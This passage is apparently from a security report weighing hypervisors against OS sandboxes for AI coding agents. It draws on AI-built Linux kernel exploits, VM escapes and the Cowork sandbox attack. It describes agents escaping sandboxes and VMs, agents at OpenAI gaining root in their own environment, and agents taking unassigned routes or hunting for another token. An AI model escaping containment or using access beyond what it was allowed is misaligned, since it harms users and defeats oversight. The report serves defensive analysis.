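The flaws are harder to count because an agent can exploit a different flaw from the one it was assigned. In an early run, human reviewers found that this had happened in 20 of the 200 successful root exploits the agents claimed. OpenAI then added an independent check. Even if the final count had the same 10% error, about 853 flaws would remain, at roughly $1,420 each.

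In a sample of the agents' exploits, OpenAI found ten techniques that were new to both the company and the outside experts it consulted.

### July, October and a hardened kernel

OpenAI has reported costs for two other sets of exploits. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, gives the results of a July run with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested the pipeline on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google program that pays researchers for exploits against a hardened Linux kernel with fewer features open to attack.

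| Run | Root exploits | API cost | Cost per exploit |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| July, GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | $3,095 |
| October, unreleased cyber model | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,280 |
| Adapted kernelCTF | 21 | $32,936 | $1,568 |

(OpenAI rounds the October figure down to $1,279.)

The cost per exploit fell by 59% between July and October, but the model was not the only change. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) notes that Linux developers had spent three months strengthening the code. That should have made the October search harder. OpenAI may also have improved the pipeline. The costs are measured in API credits, the company's charge for using its models, so OpenAI itself sets the price of running an unreleased model.

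OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much in October as in July and found 5.7 times as many exploitable flaws. The stronger model evidently found many flaws that the July run had missed, since a larger search should have cost more per exploit if the July run had already found most of the easy ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber had produced only 24 such exploits a month before the July run.

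In the kernelCTF test, Google's hardening raised the cost per exploit by only 23% over the October run. OpenAI's pipeline produced 21 root exploits in 112 hours, while Google's program had accepted 26 from all researchers so far in 2026. However, Google had not accepted OpenAI's 21, and the test used an adapted setting. With so few exploits, the average cost could also have been quite different in a second test.

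An attacker would probably care more about the total cost than the average, because they have to pay for the search before knowing what it will find. OpenAI spent about $33,000 on the whole kernelCTF test. An organized criminal group could afford that, if it had a comparable model and people who could build the pipeline.

### How far to trust the price

The figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment without the model. TechRadar compares the post to guerrilla marketing for a model that OpenAI doesn't name, but concludes that the results can't be ignored. That seems right, because although OpenAI benefits if readers believe its cyber model is powerful, it is also sending the flaws and patches to the kernel's maintainers, who can check them.

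By the time OpenAI finished its analysis, 61 of the 948 flaws already had fixes in the main version of Linux. Infobae reports that the maintainers made these fixes on their own, so other people had evidently found some of the same flaws.

Work at Anthropic also supports the general trend. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model wrote local privilege escalation exploits for Linux and other operating systems without human help. In *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes using Claude Code to find several remotely exploitable Linux kernel flaws. He had never found one before and called it "very, very, very hard to do". OECD's *AI Tools Uncover Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026), a machine-written summary, credits AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI with finding Fragnesia, a flaw that gave ordinary users root on all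 major Linux distributions. None of these accounts gives a cost that would confirm OpenAI's figure.

The $1,279 figure excludes the salaries of the people who built the pipeline and reviewed its results. Infobae reports that OpenAI considers its costs an upper limit because it expects better tools to make the process cheaper. That is plausible for the computing costs, but an attacker starting from nothing would still have to pay for the engineering. The attacker could, however, skip the patches and most of the review.

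OpenAI's estimate of what the exploits are worth is less convincing. OpenAI multiplies 948 by the prizes that two contests have paid for a Linux exploit, $20,000 and $70,000, to get $18.9 million to $66.3 million. But no buyer needs hundreds of exploits that do the same thing, and a supply that large would lower the price.

### What a sandbox would have blocked

All 948 exploits worked from an ordinary account on a desktop system. A sandboxed command runs under the same kind of account but can reach less of the kernel, so some of the exploits would fail in the sandbox. The case for a hypervisor depends on how many would still work, and OpenAI's headline figures do not include that number.

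The risk from kernel exploits would depend on which parts of the kernel the sandbox closes off. OpenAI names system calls, networking, file systems and device drivers as the main areas exposed to attack. Bubblewrap can hide most device files, so a command can't open the drivers behind them. A separate network namespace cuts off outside servers, but a command may still be able to use the kernel's networking code inside it. A seccomp filter can block the system calls that lead to that code.

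File rules can protect credentials very well against ordinary commands, but they do much less to protect the kernel. Landlock can keep a command from reading the developer's SSH keys. The command still uses the kernel's file code every time it opens a project file, though, and it can still reach most kernel flaws.

A coding agent also needs access to more of the kernel than many other sandboxed programs. Its compilers, test runners and package managers start processes, share memory, watch files for changes and open local connections. The filter has to allow the system calls for all of this, which exposes any flaws in the kernel code that handles them. If the filter blocks too much, builds fail for no obvious reason, and the developer may turn the sandbox off.

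If only 1% of the 948 flaws were exploitable from inside the sandbox, an attacker would still have about nine ways to take over the machine and would need only one. The sandbox would have to block about 99.9% of the flaws to leave fewer than one exploitable on average.

A filter could still make an exploit much more expensive. If an attacker had to repeat OpenAI's entire search and could use only 1% of the results, each usable exploit would cost about $128,000. If 6.4% were usable, each would cost $20,000, the same as the contest price. But an attacker who knew the sandbox's rules could search only the code that the sandbox leaves exposed. The kernelCTF test suggests such a search might cost much less than $128,000 per exploit, although Google's hardened kernel isn't the same as a coding agent's sandbox.

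Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview combined four flaws into a web browser exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Browsers can usually confine a web page more tightly than a developer can confine a build, so such a model could probably also escape an OS sandbox around a coding agent.

The most useful test would be to run OpenAI's 948 exploits inside the default Linux sandboxes of Codex and Claude Code. OpenAI is in a good position to do this, since it has the exploits and makes Codex.

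### Is an unpatched account as good as root?

Based on the run, OpenAI argues that in the near and medium term, access to a low-privilege account on a system without the latest patches should be considered "functionally equivalent to root access" for a well-resourced attacker. The Indian Express quotes the full statement.

The claim is reasonable for an attacker who can run ordinary programs on the machine. If anything, it understates what OpenAI's pipeline could do. The pipeline attacked the latest kernel, and most of the 948 flaws had no fix yet, so an attacker with the same tools could have gained root even on a fully updated machine. Updates still stop attackers who rely on public exploits.

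A sandboxed command has fewer ways to reach the kernel than the account in OpenAI's test, so it is not necessarily equivalent to root. The attacker must also want this particular machine enough to use an exploit on it, and the second IronWorm apparently didn't include one even when exploits for Copy Fail were free.

The claim therefore raises the probability of the third of the five conditions much more for a skilled attacker with a chosen target than for someone who writes a typical malicious package. A developer at a company that such attackers target should assume that the attackers can obtain a Linux kernel exploit if they need one. The main uncertainty is then whether the exploit works from inside the sandbox.

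OpenAI recommends adding isolation to systems in general, and names gVisor and Firecracker, which runs microVMs on Linux. In June, the default Linux sandbox for Codex, its own coding agent, still relied on the host kernel. This is consistent with the recommendation, because a default has to work on millions of machines with little setup, and a company with more to lose can add a second boundary.

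### Whether patches can keep up

The same pipeline can help defenders, since it writes a patch for each flaw it exploits. But before that patch protects a developer's machine, someone has to review it, the maintainers have to accept it, the distribution has to release it, and the developer usually has to restart the computer.

Ten days after the October run began, 61 of the 948 flaws had fixes in the main version of Linux, another 43 had patches in preparation, and people were publicly discussing 299 more. If these groups don't overlap, the other 545 had no public fix or discussion. OpenAI says it has sent the maintainers hundreds of reports, starting with the most serious, and will send the rest gradually. Meanwhile, it holds working exploits for hundreds of unfixed flaws, and those exploits would be extremely valuable to anyone who stole them.

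Public discussion of a flaw helps attackers as well as maintainers. Finding a flaw somewhere in 40 million lines of code is much harder than writing an exploit for one that someone has already described. OpenAI expects that models less capable than the best ones may be able to write exploits for flaws that have been described.

Maintainers were already short of time. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites research from the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that, in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. The Linux kernel has far more contributors, but the finding probably applies to many of the packages an agent installs. OpenAI began a program called Patch the Planet to help such projects, and an initial five-day effort found hundreds of issues and got dozens of patches accepted.

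The number of publicly disclosed flaws is also rising. Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to The Indian Express. Those figures cover all kinds of software, so they don't measure the danger to the Linux kernel. ENTER.CO reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre believes AI tools have "almost certainly" increased the discovery of zero-days.

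A simple model shows why a higher rate of discovery matters even to developers who update promptly. Suppose that n usable kernel exploits become public each year, at random times, and that the developer's machine gets each fix d days later. The chance that at least one of them works on a given day is

1 − e^(−n × d / 365)

| Usable exploits made public each year | Fix arrives after 2 days | Fix arrives after 14 days |
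| :- | :- | :- |
| 10 | 5% | 32% |
| 100 | 42% | 98% |

A developer who gets fixes within two days is usually safe from public exploits if ten usable ones appear each year, but is exposed on about two days in five if a hundred do. These rates are illustrative. An exploit is usable only if it works from inside the developer's sandbox, so a good filter reduces the number of usable exploits (n). Faster updates reduce the days of exposure to each one (d), but not to zero when an exploit appears before the fix.

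In the long run, AI could help defenders more than attackers. The kernel contains a finite number of flaws at any time, and each fix removes one for everyone who installs it. If AI tools also checked new code before release, fewer flaws would replace the old ones. The October run shows little sign of this yet, since it found more than five times as many exploitable flaws as the July run despite three months of work on the kernel. In the meantime, developers who update slowly face the greatest danger, because attackers can use each published fix to find the flaw it repairs.

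### Who can use these models

An attacker would need a similar model to match OpenAI's low costs. OpenAI had not released the October model when it published the results. It also restricts GPT-6 Astra, which *Path to Astra* rates as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for it.

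These limits are worth having, but they protect less than the secrecy of the October model might suggest. Developers were using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex in July, the same month it produced 166 root exploits. OpenAI's safeguards would presumably have stopped an ordinary customer from running the same search, but that protection depended on the safeguards resisting people who try to get around them. Carlini's results also came from Claude Code, which anyone can buy, although an Anthropic researcher may not face the same restrictions as a customer.

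Open-weight models are harder to restrict because users can remove the safeguards. But the models' developers still have to catch up with the leading companies, which gives defenders time to fix flaws.

The software around the model may shorten the delay. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) tests whether an openly available workflow could repeat one of Anthropic's best-known results, the discovery of a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. The workflow proposes a possible flaw, then runs the code to check it. The author, who had added the flawed code in 1998, started with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model than Mythos Preview. But he pointed the workflow at code he knew contained a flaw, which is much easier than searching an entire operating system. Finding a flaw is also only part of writing an exploit.

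The delay from restricting the best models gives more protection against zero-days than against known flaws. A criminal can attack an outdated laptop with a public exploit, or ask a weaker model to write one from a published description of the flaw. The restrictions are therefore not a reason to postpone kernel updates.

### What the Linux results mean for a Mac

OpenAI's costs can't be applied to macOS because Apple's kernel has different code and protections. Apple also doesn't publish all of the kernel's source, and a pipeline built to read source code would have to work differently on the unpublished parts, which might raise the cost considerably. But a large search might also find many flaws, because fewer outsiders have examined the code.

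Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview produced exploits on "other operating systems" is too general to settle whether the Linux results apply to macOS. Its account mentions results on OpenBSD and FreeBSD, which are less common on developers' laptops. The Linux results give a Mac user who relies on Seatbelt reason to be cautious about any large kernel, but they are not an estimate of what an attack on macOS would cost.

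### Agents that supply the exploit themselves

A malicious package will contain a kernel exploit only if its author thinks the exploit is worth the effort. An agent can find its own way out of a sandbox without an attacker making that decision, so a lack of interest among criminals offers no protection against it. SecurityWeek reports that on 19 July 2026, agents at OpenAI used a known Linux kernel flaw to gain root in the company's own environment. In SandboxEscapeBench, a public test in which a model with a shell inside a container tries to get out, models could find and exploit weaknesses that the testers had put there.

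The July incident is the more worrying of the two for developers because it happened in a real company's systems. SecurityWeek reports that it was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. But it is only one incident, and it happened in an AI laboratory, where agents may do very different work from those on a developer's laptop.

In escape tests, the testers give the model a reason to break out, make sure a way out exists, and often remove safeguards to measure what the model can do. A developer who asks for a bug fix does none of this, and attacking the kernel would be an unusual departure from the task.

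Ordinary coding tasks can also give an agent a reason to get around a sandbox. For example, an agent told to make a build work may find that the build fails because the sandbox blocks a download. When the agent at PocketOS hit a credential problem, it searched for another token. In OpenAI's early run, some agents reached root through a flaw other than the one assigned to them. This shows that an agent can reach its goal by a route its instructions didn't call for, but it isn't evidence that a coding agent would attack a kernel, because these agents had been told to gain root.

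A coding agent is unlikely to discover a new kernel flaw and write an exploit for it while fixing a bug, because of the cost. If a coding session uses $5 of computing, the average exploit in the October run cost as much as 256 sessions. Using a public exploit for a known flaw takes far less work, and the agents used a known flaw on 19 July. Kernel updates remove most of this risk, and a sandbox without general internet access makes it harder for the agent to obtain the exploit. A long unattended job with a large budget is more dangerous, because the agent has more time to try alternatives after the sandbox blocks it.

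A better test would give agents thousands of ordinary programming tasks in a sandbox that blocks something useful, on a disposable machine with a known kernel flaw. The testers would not mention the flaw or ask for an escape. They would record how often agents tried to attack the kernel, and whether attempts were more common in longer tasks.

The test would have to be large. If no agent attacked the kernel in 10,000 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. At that rate, a developer who runs 1,000 sessions a year would see such an attack about once every three years. The loss might be small if the agent did nothing more than finish a build. But it would have root on the developer's machine, and the next mistaken `rm` command could delete files that the sandbox was supposed to protect.

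## How much a hypervisor adds to an OS sandbox

When an attacker has a working kernel exploit, a virtual machine protects the host only if the attacker can't also break out through the hypervisor. This is the fourth of the five conditions. Researchers escaped from virtual machines several times in 2025 and 2026, often with help from AI models. They found weak points in the boundary, some of which depend on settings that a developer can change.

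### Why a guest kernel exploit does not reach the host

An attacker who takes over a guest kernel still has no direct access to the host's files or memory. The guest kernel decides how its programs share memory, but the processor checks the guest's memory accesses against a second set of tables, which the hypervisor controls and the guest cannot change. These tables limit the guest to the memory the host has assigned to it. When the guest needs something from outside, such as a network connection, software on the host has to handle the request.

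An attacker who controls the guest can attack that software. On Linux, it has four main parts:

- KVM, the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines on the processor
- the virtual machine monitor, a program such as QEMU or Firecracker that sets up the virtual machine and emulates its devices
- the host kernel's networking code, which often carries the guest's traffic
- services that cross the boundary by design, such as file sharing

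Two of these parts belong to the host kernel, so a virtual machine on Linux still exposes some of it. It exposes much less than an OS sandbox does, because programs in the guest make their system calls to the guest kernel.

STAR Labs' *Lessons From Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) explains how one team chose where to attack a hypervisor. The team considered device emulation, nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another) and the host side of virtio, a standard way to pass disk and network data between guest and host. It chose device emulation because that code handles the most attacker-controlled input for its size, and later escaped from a major hypervisor.

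KVM has had serious flaws too. *Januscape Linux VM Escape Flaw Affects Intel and AMD Systems* (Underhill, 2026) describes a flaw that could let a guest run code on the host. It had been in KVM for about 16 years before Linux developers fixed it in June 2026. Google paid $250,000 for the discovery, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). That is 12.5 times the $20,000 Pwn2Own has historically paid for a Linux privilege escalation, which suggests that escapes are harder to find. But the price may also reflect Google's large cloud business, which gives it more to lose from an escape than most buyers.

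Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, emulates very few devices. It normally runs inside a companion program, the jailer, which confines it with ordinary Linux restrictions. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes the jailer as a "second line of defense" in case someone escapes the virtual machine. The same bulletin reports a flaw in the jailer that could let an attacker overwrite host files.

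Another Firecracker flaw could let an attacker with root in the guest crash the monitor, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-5747*. The attacker might also have been able to run code on the host, but only under further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. The flaw was in an optional feature, and AWS says the default configuration was not vulnerable.

File sharing can expose the host without any kernel flaw. Kata Containers runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines. Before version 3.31.0, its default settings let anyone who could create a container reconfigure the file-sharing service to expose the host's files, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210* (2026). An agent that can only run commands inside an existing container could not normally do this.

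Macs have a different kernel and usually use Apple's hypervisor, but they can also run QEMU. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes an escape from QEMU and UTM, a Mac app built on QEMU. Calif found the escape by pairing AI models with human experts. Apple requires Mac App Store apps to run in its App Sandbox, so an attacker who took over the store version of UTM would still be inside an OS sandbox.

### An ordinary virtual machine and Firecracker

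Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports a test by one of the security company's researchers. He told an agent using GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from a virtual machine and read a file on the host, his own Linux development machine running Debian 12. The agent could do anything inside the guest. He strengthened the setup after each of the first two attempts, then tried Firecracker.

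| Setup | Flaws the agent used | Result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| QEMU and KVM, kernel not fully updated | Januscape | Host froze |
| The same, with all Debian updates | Two flaws in a networking library, without fixes in Debian 12 | Escape |
| Newest QEMU and networking library, fewer features | Three zero-days and one kernel flaw without a fix in Debian 12 | Escape |
| Firecracker | Kernel flaws that Linux developers had already fixed | Host froze, no escape |

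Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but in the first attempt the agent crashed the host before reading the file. The researcher has no doubt that the agent would have succeeded with more work.

The third attempt matters most for a careful developer, because no update could have fixed the three zero-days. The agent worked for about 12 hours at a stretch, abandoned several approaches, and needed the researcher to restart the machine when it froze.

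Small details of the setup also limited what the agent could do. The agent found a flaw in QEMU's display code but couldn't use it because the virtual machine had no display. It also attacked the host's printing service, but AppArmor, a Linux access control system, kept it from reaching the file. A developer can get some of the same protection by removing devices the agent doesn't need and limiting its access to services on the host.

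The test doesn't show how often a coding agent would escape during ordinary work, because it used one machine and a specialized model told to break out. The researcher had also turned off the host's protections against processor flaws, although neither successful escape depended on that. He concludes that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain such an agent, and that Firecracker is much harder to escape but might have failed with more time.

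### PwnEscape

In October 2026, Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai disclosed PwnEscape, a Linux flaw that he had used to escape from Firecracker and run code as root on the host. iTnews reports that the flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, not in Firecracker or KVM. A small virtual machine monitor could not prevent the attack, because the host kernel still had to process the guest's network traffic.

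Yibelo was competing in a contest run by Vercel, a cloud company, which offered up to $50,000 per report and $1 million in total for escapes from its Vercel Sandbox between 18 August and 1 September (Vercel, 2026). The sandbox runs each customer's code in a Firecracker microVM, and Vercel assumes that an attacker fully controls the guest kernel. Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that his team found the flaw within three days.

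The team used GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning model and spent less than $700 on it, according to iTnews. That is less than OpenAI's $1,279 average for an ordinary Linux root exploit, but OpenAI's average covers a whole search, while the $700 covers only one successful team. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* notes that the researchers also directed the investigation and checked its results, and their time isn't in the figure. Vercel's contest was open to the public but, according to Yibelo, it produced only one finding rated critical. If 100 teams had each spent $700 and one had succeeded, the computing cost per escape would have been $70,000.

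Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that the team could read host memory on Vercel's production servers, about 32 bytes per packet. It gained full control only on its own laboratory machines, where it ran Firecracker as root without the jailer. iTnews points out that production systems are not meant to run this way. The jailer would have given Firecracker fewer privileges, so an attacker who took it over could have done less.

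A more determined attacker might still have escaped Firecracker's jailer, because the jailer relies on the host kernel to enforce its restrictions. The researchers say they could also change selected parts of that kernel's memory, according to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*, but they did not demonstrate an escape from a jailed Firecracker.

Amazon Web Services said on 15 October that the flaw did not affect its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services, and that their customers did not need to do anything. But anyone who runs their own KVM host with the affected kind of networking, including a developer running a microVM on a Linux laptop, has to update the host kernel and restart. The flaw can't give a guest control of a Mac or Windows host in this way, because the host kernel isn't Linux.

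The fix reached the main version of Linux on 14 October. Debian and Amazon Linux then released fixed kernels, but Ubuntu and SUSE were still working on theirs at the end of the month, iTnews reports. An attacker might have needed less time than that. Adel Ka, a security specialist at Perplexity AI, told Cybernews readers that he rediscovered the flaw with an AI assistant in under two hours after seeing a screenshot of the bounty. Nobody has confirmed an attack that used the flaw.

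Before the disclosure, attackers would probably have saved this escape, like other zero-days, for valuable targets such as shared cloud servers. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* quotes an engineer's claim that criminals would pay $1 million for it, but the claim is only a social media comment.

### When the guest enforces the rules

A guest kernel exploit can also reach the host's files without a hypervisor flaw if the virtual machine relies on the guest kernel to protect them. In July 2026, the company Accomplish AI reported such an attack against Claude Cowork on a Mac. *Researchers Walk an AI Agent Out of Its Sandbox* (2026) says that the team connected one folder, typed one prompt, and watched the agent read and write files elsewhere on the Mac. The agent could access SSH keys and cloud credentials, and no permission prompt appeared. The attack combined a Linux kernel flaw with four gaps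 in the sandbox's design.

Anthropic had described a design in which the guest could see only the user's chosen workspace and a `.claude` folder. Accomplish AI showed that an attacker who compromised the guest kernel could get past this limit. The same risk exists whenever the host shares a large folder and relies on the guest to hide most of it, because an attacker who controls the guest can see the whole folder. The host should therefore share only the files the agent needs.

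SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* says Linux developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June, so it was no longer a zero-day by the time of the report. But a Mac user gets the fix only when someone updates the Linux guest, which updating macOS doesn't do. Developers who use a packaged virtual machine depend on its maker for guest updates. Anthropic had reportedly moved Cowork to its cloud by default, so the people still exposed were those who ran it locally.

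### What crosses an intact virtual machine

A hypervisor can work perfectly and still let through whatever the developer has connected to the guest:

- **The shared workspace.** The agent can read its files and, unless the developer restricts the share, change or delete them.
- **Files that host tools later execute.** Code that the agent writes in the guest can run on the host when the developer starts a build, opens an editor or uses Git. In July 2026, researchers disclosed flaws in coding-agent sandboxes that concerned how the host handled the agent's output, not kernel flaws.
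- **Credentials in the guest.** If the developer shares an SSH key or passes in an access token, malicious code there may be able to use it.
- **Approved network destinations.** The guest can send data to any service on the list, as in the earlier leak through Anthropic's own servers.
- **Helper programs on the host.** Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some have to work with other programs on the host. A request to one of these servers can therefore have effects outside the guest.

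The blogger decodebytes, in *Why your microVM sandbox solves a particular problem very well*, concludes that microVMs don't address most concerns about coding agents. If the developer puts a key inside the virtual machine, an agent can send it out without escaping. This is correct, but the blogger, who promotes an OS sandbox called nono, goes too far in assuming that valuable credentials have to be inside the virtual machine. An agent may need to push code to GitHub without needing to see the key that authorizes the push.

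A program outside the boundary can supply the key, as with the agent's own login. Vercel's firewall can add credentials to requests after they leave the microVM. Cowork gives the guest a limited token for each session, and revoking that token leaves the user's own credentials valid. Both reduce what an attacker can steal, but the attacker may still be able to use the connection during the session.

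TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the head of the software company Coder, discusses a seven-layer scoring system for agent sandboxes. One layer is isolation of the running code, and the others cover resource limits, files, networks, credentials, the actions an agent may take, and records of what it did. The system gives Landlock and seccomp 3 out of 4 for strength, so replacing them with a virtual machine could add at most one point to the isolation layer's strength score. The points don't measure the probability of an attack, but they show how a product with excellent isolation could still score badly overall.

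### When two layers fail together

Defense in depth means using several safeguards so that protection doesn't depend on any single one. How much a second safeguard helps depends on whether the two fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the failure of the other more likely.

Suppose that one layer fails in 10% of attacks and another in 2%. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in

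0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 0.2% of attacks.

Now add a shared cause that defeats both layers in 1% of attacks, while the separate failures happen at the same rates as before. Both layers then fail in

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.002 ≈ 0.012, or 1.2% of attacks.

The shared cause makes a complete failure six times as likely. Improving the second layer so that it fails in only 1% of attacks would lower the chance of complete failure from 1.2% to about 1.1%. Removing the shared cause would lower that chance to 0.2%.

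A shared kernel is the most obvious reason for several protections to fail together. If a developer runs an OS sandbox inside a virtual machine, an exploit against the guest kernel can defeat the sandbox, but the hypervisor may still protect the host. The same exploit can also defeat the network filter if it runs in the guest. If the filter runs on the host instead, defeating it requires a separate failure. On Linux, a flaw in the host kernel can defeat both the hypervisor and the jailer, because that kernel contains KVM and enforces the jailer's restrictions.

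An OS sandbox and a hypervisor can fail together if they enforce the same policy, even when both work as designed. For example, two proxies with the same list of approved destinations will both allow an upload to a service on the list.

Both failures also depend on the attacker's ability. Someone who can write a new exploit for an OS sandbox is more likely than other attackers to be able to escape a virtual machine. Suppose 100 attackers can defeat an OS sandbox. Of these, 95 use a public exploit and cannot escape a virtual machine, while the other five have an advanced AI model and escape 60% of the time. A hypervisor would stop 97 of the 100 on average. But if only those five target a particular company, it would stop 40% of the attacks there.

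The probability of the fourth condition therefore depends on the attacker. It may be close to one for a mass campaign that uses a public kernel exploit and much lower for a team that has chosen a specific target.

### Red Hat's test

In July 2026, Red Hat published results from a test of isolation and network policy, separately and together. It ran three copies of the same coding agent, each in its own pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers). The first ran in a Kata virtual machine with no limit on where it could send data. The second ran in an ordinary container with NVIDIA's OpenShell, an OS sandbox that also controls network connections. The third ran in OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine.

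In the first attack, a command read the agent's environment variables, which can include access keys, and sent them to a server the testers controlled. This imitated a prompt injection hidden in a Git patch. The testers ran the command themselves instead of waiting for the model to follow the injected instruction, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection.

The second attack used Copy Fail to change a harmless test file. The testers then started a fresh container from the same image on the same machine and checked whether the change was visible there. If it was, the attack had crossed the boundary between containers.

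| Protection | Sending out the environment variables | Copy Fail |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Virtual machine only | Succeeded | Failed |
| OpenShell only | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Both | Blocked | Failed |

Only the combination stopped both attacks. The Copy Fail result is direct evidence that a second kernel adds protection, because the exploit succeeded while OpenShell's Landlock, seccomp and network restrictions were all active.

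The first attack is weaker evidence about hypervisors. It succeeded in the virtual machine because the testers had given that pod no network policy. A virtual machine with the same list of destinations as OpenShell could have blocked it, so OpenShell's advantage came from its policy and doesn't show that an OS sandbox controls traffic better than a virtual machine.

The label "host compromised" in Red Hat's results also overstates what the testers demonstrated. The exploit changed a file that another container could see, which is a real breach of isolation, but the testers did not take over the host. Copy Fail failed inside Kata because of the way Kata shares files, so the tests did not show whether the hypervisor would confine a compromised guest kernel. Red Hat expects that it would, and the processor's separation of memory supports that expectation.

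A stricter filter in the OS sandbox might have stopped Copy Fail, which uses the kernel's encryption interface. Red Hat argues that blocking that interface would break other software, but most programs do their encryption in ordinary libraries, so many developers could probably block it without noticing a difference. An updated kernel would also have stopped this exploit. Neither measure would necessarily stop the next one, but a second kernel can help against exploits that nobody has anticipated.

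An attacker could exploit the guest kernel, then use that control to disable OpenShell and send out the agent's credentials, but the test does not cover this combination. Red Hat acknowledges that a kernel exploit could corrupt a security program that shares the kernel. In the combined setup, OpenShell ran inside the guest, so the virtual machine might have protected the host without preventing the leak.

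Red Hat ran the test on OpenShift, which it sells, and used only two attacks, both chosen to show the difference between the products. It has published the files needed to repeat the attacks. A useful next test would give all three setups the same network policy, place the filter outside the guest, and try several kernel exploits, including some that succeed inside the virtual machine.

### The software around the hypervisor

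Anthropic reports that in its own products, the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor had been dependable, while the proxy it wrote itself had failed. It concludes that established isolation software has survived years of attacks, and that the newer software around it is often weaker. The published attack chain against Cowork fits this pattern because it relied on gaps in the product's design.

Januscape and PwnEscape show that age and wide use don't make code secure. The first flaw was in KVM for about 16 years, and Gerke reports that developers traced the second to a 2008 version of Linux. AI models make it easier to search old code that people had stopped examining closely. Anthropic's experience is still useful evidence about which part is likely to fail first, because a mistake in a new proxy may take much less skill to exploit than flaws like these.

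Vercel runs its firewall on the host, where code in the guest can't disable it, while Anthropic's session check runs inside the guest. A developer can use both, with a proxy in the guest to identify requests and a firewall on the host to limit destinations. If an attacker takes over the guest, the firewall still works, although the attacker can reach any destination the firewall allows.

A virtual machine can also make attacks harder to detect. Companies often install software on employees' computers to monitor for suspicious activity, but Anthropic found that this software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterward, but these don't replace live monitoring. A company that replaces an OS sandbox with an unmonitored virtual machine may stop more kernel exploits but take longer to notice that workspace files were stolen.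 Recording network connections on the host restores some visibility, even if the attacker controls the guest.

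## Whether the added protection is worth its cost

A hypervisor is proportionate to the risk if the protection it adds to a good OS sandbox outweighs the extra burden of using it. This comparison excludes harm that the OS sandbox already prevents. It also excludes the work of writing file and network rules, because either boundary needs them.

### Expected benefit in a year

For hostile code, the five conditions from the first section reduce to a short formula:

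yearly benefit = q × f × h × L

- q is the chance that hostile code runs in the developer's sandbox during the year.
- f is the share of such code with a kernel exploit that works from inside the sandbox.
- h is the chance that the hypervisor then holds.
- L is the loss beyond what the sandbox policy already allows.

Suppose an attacker with full control of a machine would cost its owner $250,000, of which $50,000 is the value of the source code in the workspace. Hostile code can read the workspace with either boundary in place, so L excludes that $50,000 and is $200,000.

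Suppose q is 2% and h is 95%. If every hostile program had a working kernel exploit, the hypervisor would save 0.02 × 0.95 × $200,000 = $3,800 a year. It would save $38 a year at f = 1% and $760 at f = 20%. If the hypervisor costs $300 a year, it pays for itself when f is above 300 / 3,800, or about 8%.

The evidence doesn't establish whether the true figure is above or below 8%. Investigators have described no kernel exploits in the packages covered earlier, but exploits have become much cheaper, and nobody has published how many of OpenAI's 948 would work from inside an agent's sandbox.

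Cheaper safeguards can weaken the case for a hypervisor. If the developer moves production credentials off the laptop, L might fall from $200,000 to $40,000, and the break-even f would rise to about 39%. Waiting a day before installing new packages lowers q, which also raises the break-even f. It makes sense to take these steps first and then ask whether a hypervisor is still worth its cost.

The table applies the formula to different users, with illustrative values for all inputs. The maintainer and the company have a lower h because skilled attackers are more likely to target them.

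| User | q | h | L | Yearly cost | Break-even f |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Solo developer with little to steal | 1% | 95% | $20,000 | $300 | Above 100% |
| Developer in the example | 2% | 95% | $200,000 | $300 | 8% |
| Maintainer of a popular package, own losses only | 2% | 80% | $50,000 | $300 | 38% |
| The same maintainer, with users' losses included | 2% | 80% | $2 million | $300 | 0.9% |
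| Company running agents unattended, per machine | 5% | 80% | $500,000 | $500 | 2.5% |

For the solo developer, the hypervisor would not pay for itself even if every hostile program carried a working exploit. It could be worth the money if it cost much less than $300 or had other uses.

The maintainer's two rows differ because most of the harm from a stolen publishing token falls on other people. A maintainer who counts only personal losses therefore has little reason to pay for a virtual machine. The package's users have a strong reason to pay for one, so companies that depend on the package could reasonably fund its maintainer's protection.

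The company's row assumes that agents left running overnight install more packages, that nobody is watching when something goes wrong, and that each machine's loss is separate. If any one laptop gives access to the same production systems, the company can lose those systems only once, so multiplying L by the number of machines would exaggerate the benefit.

### Startup time and memory

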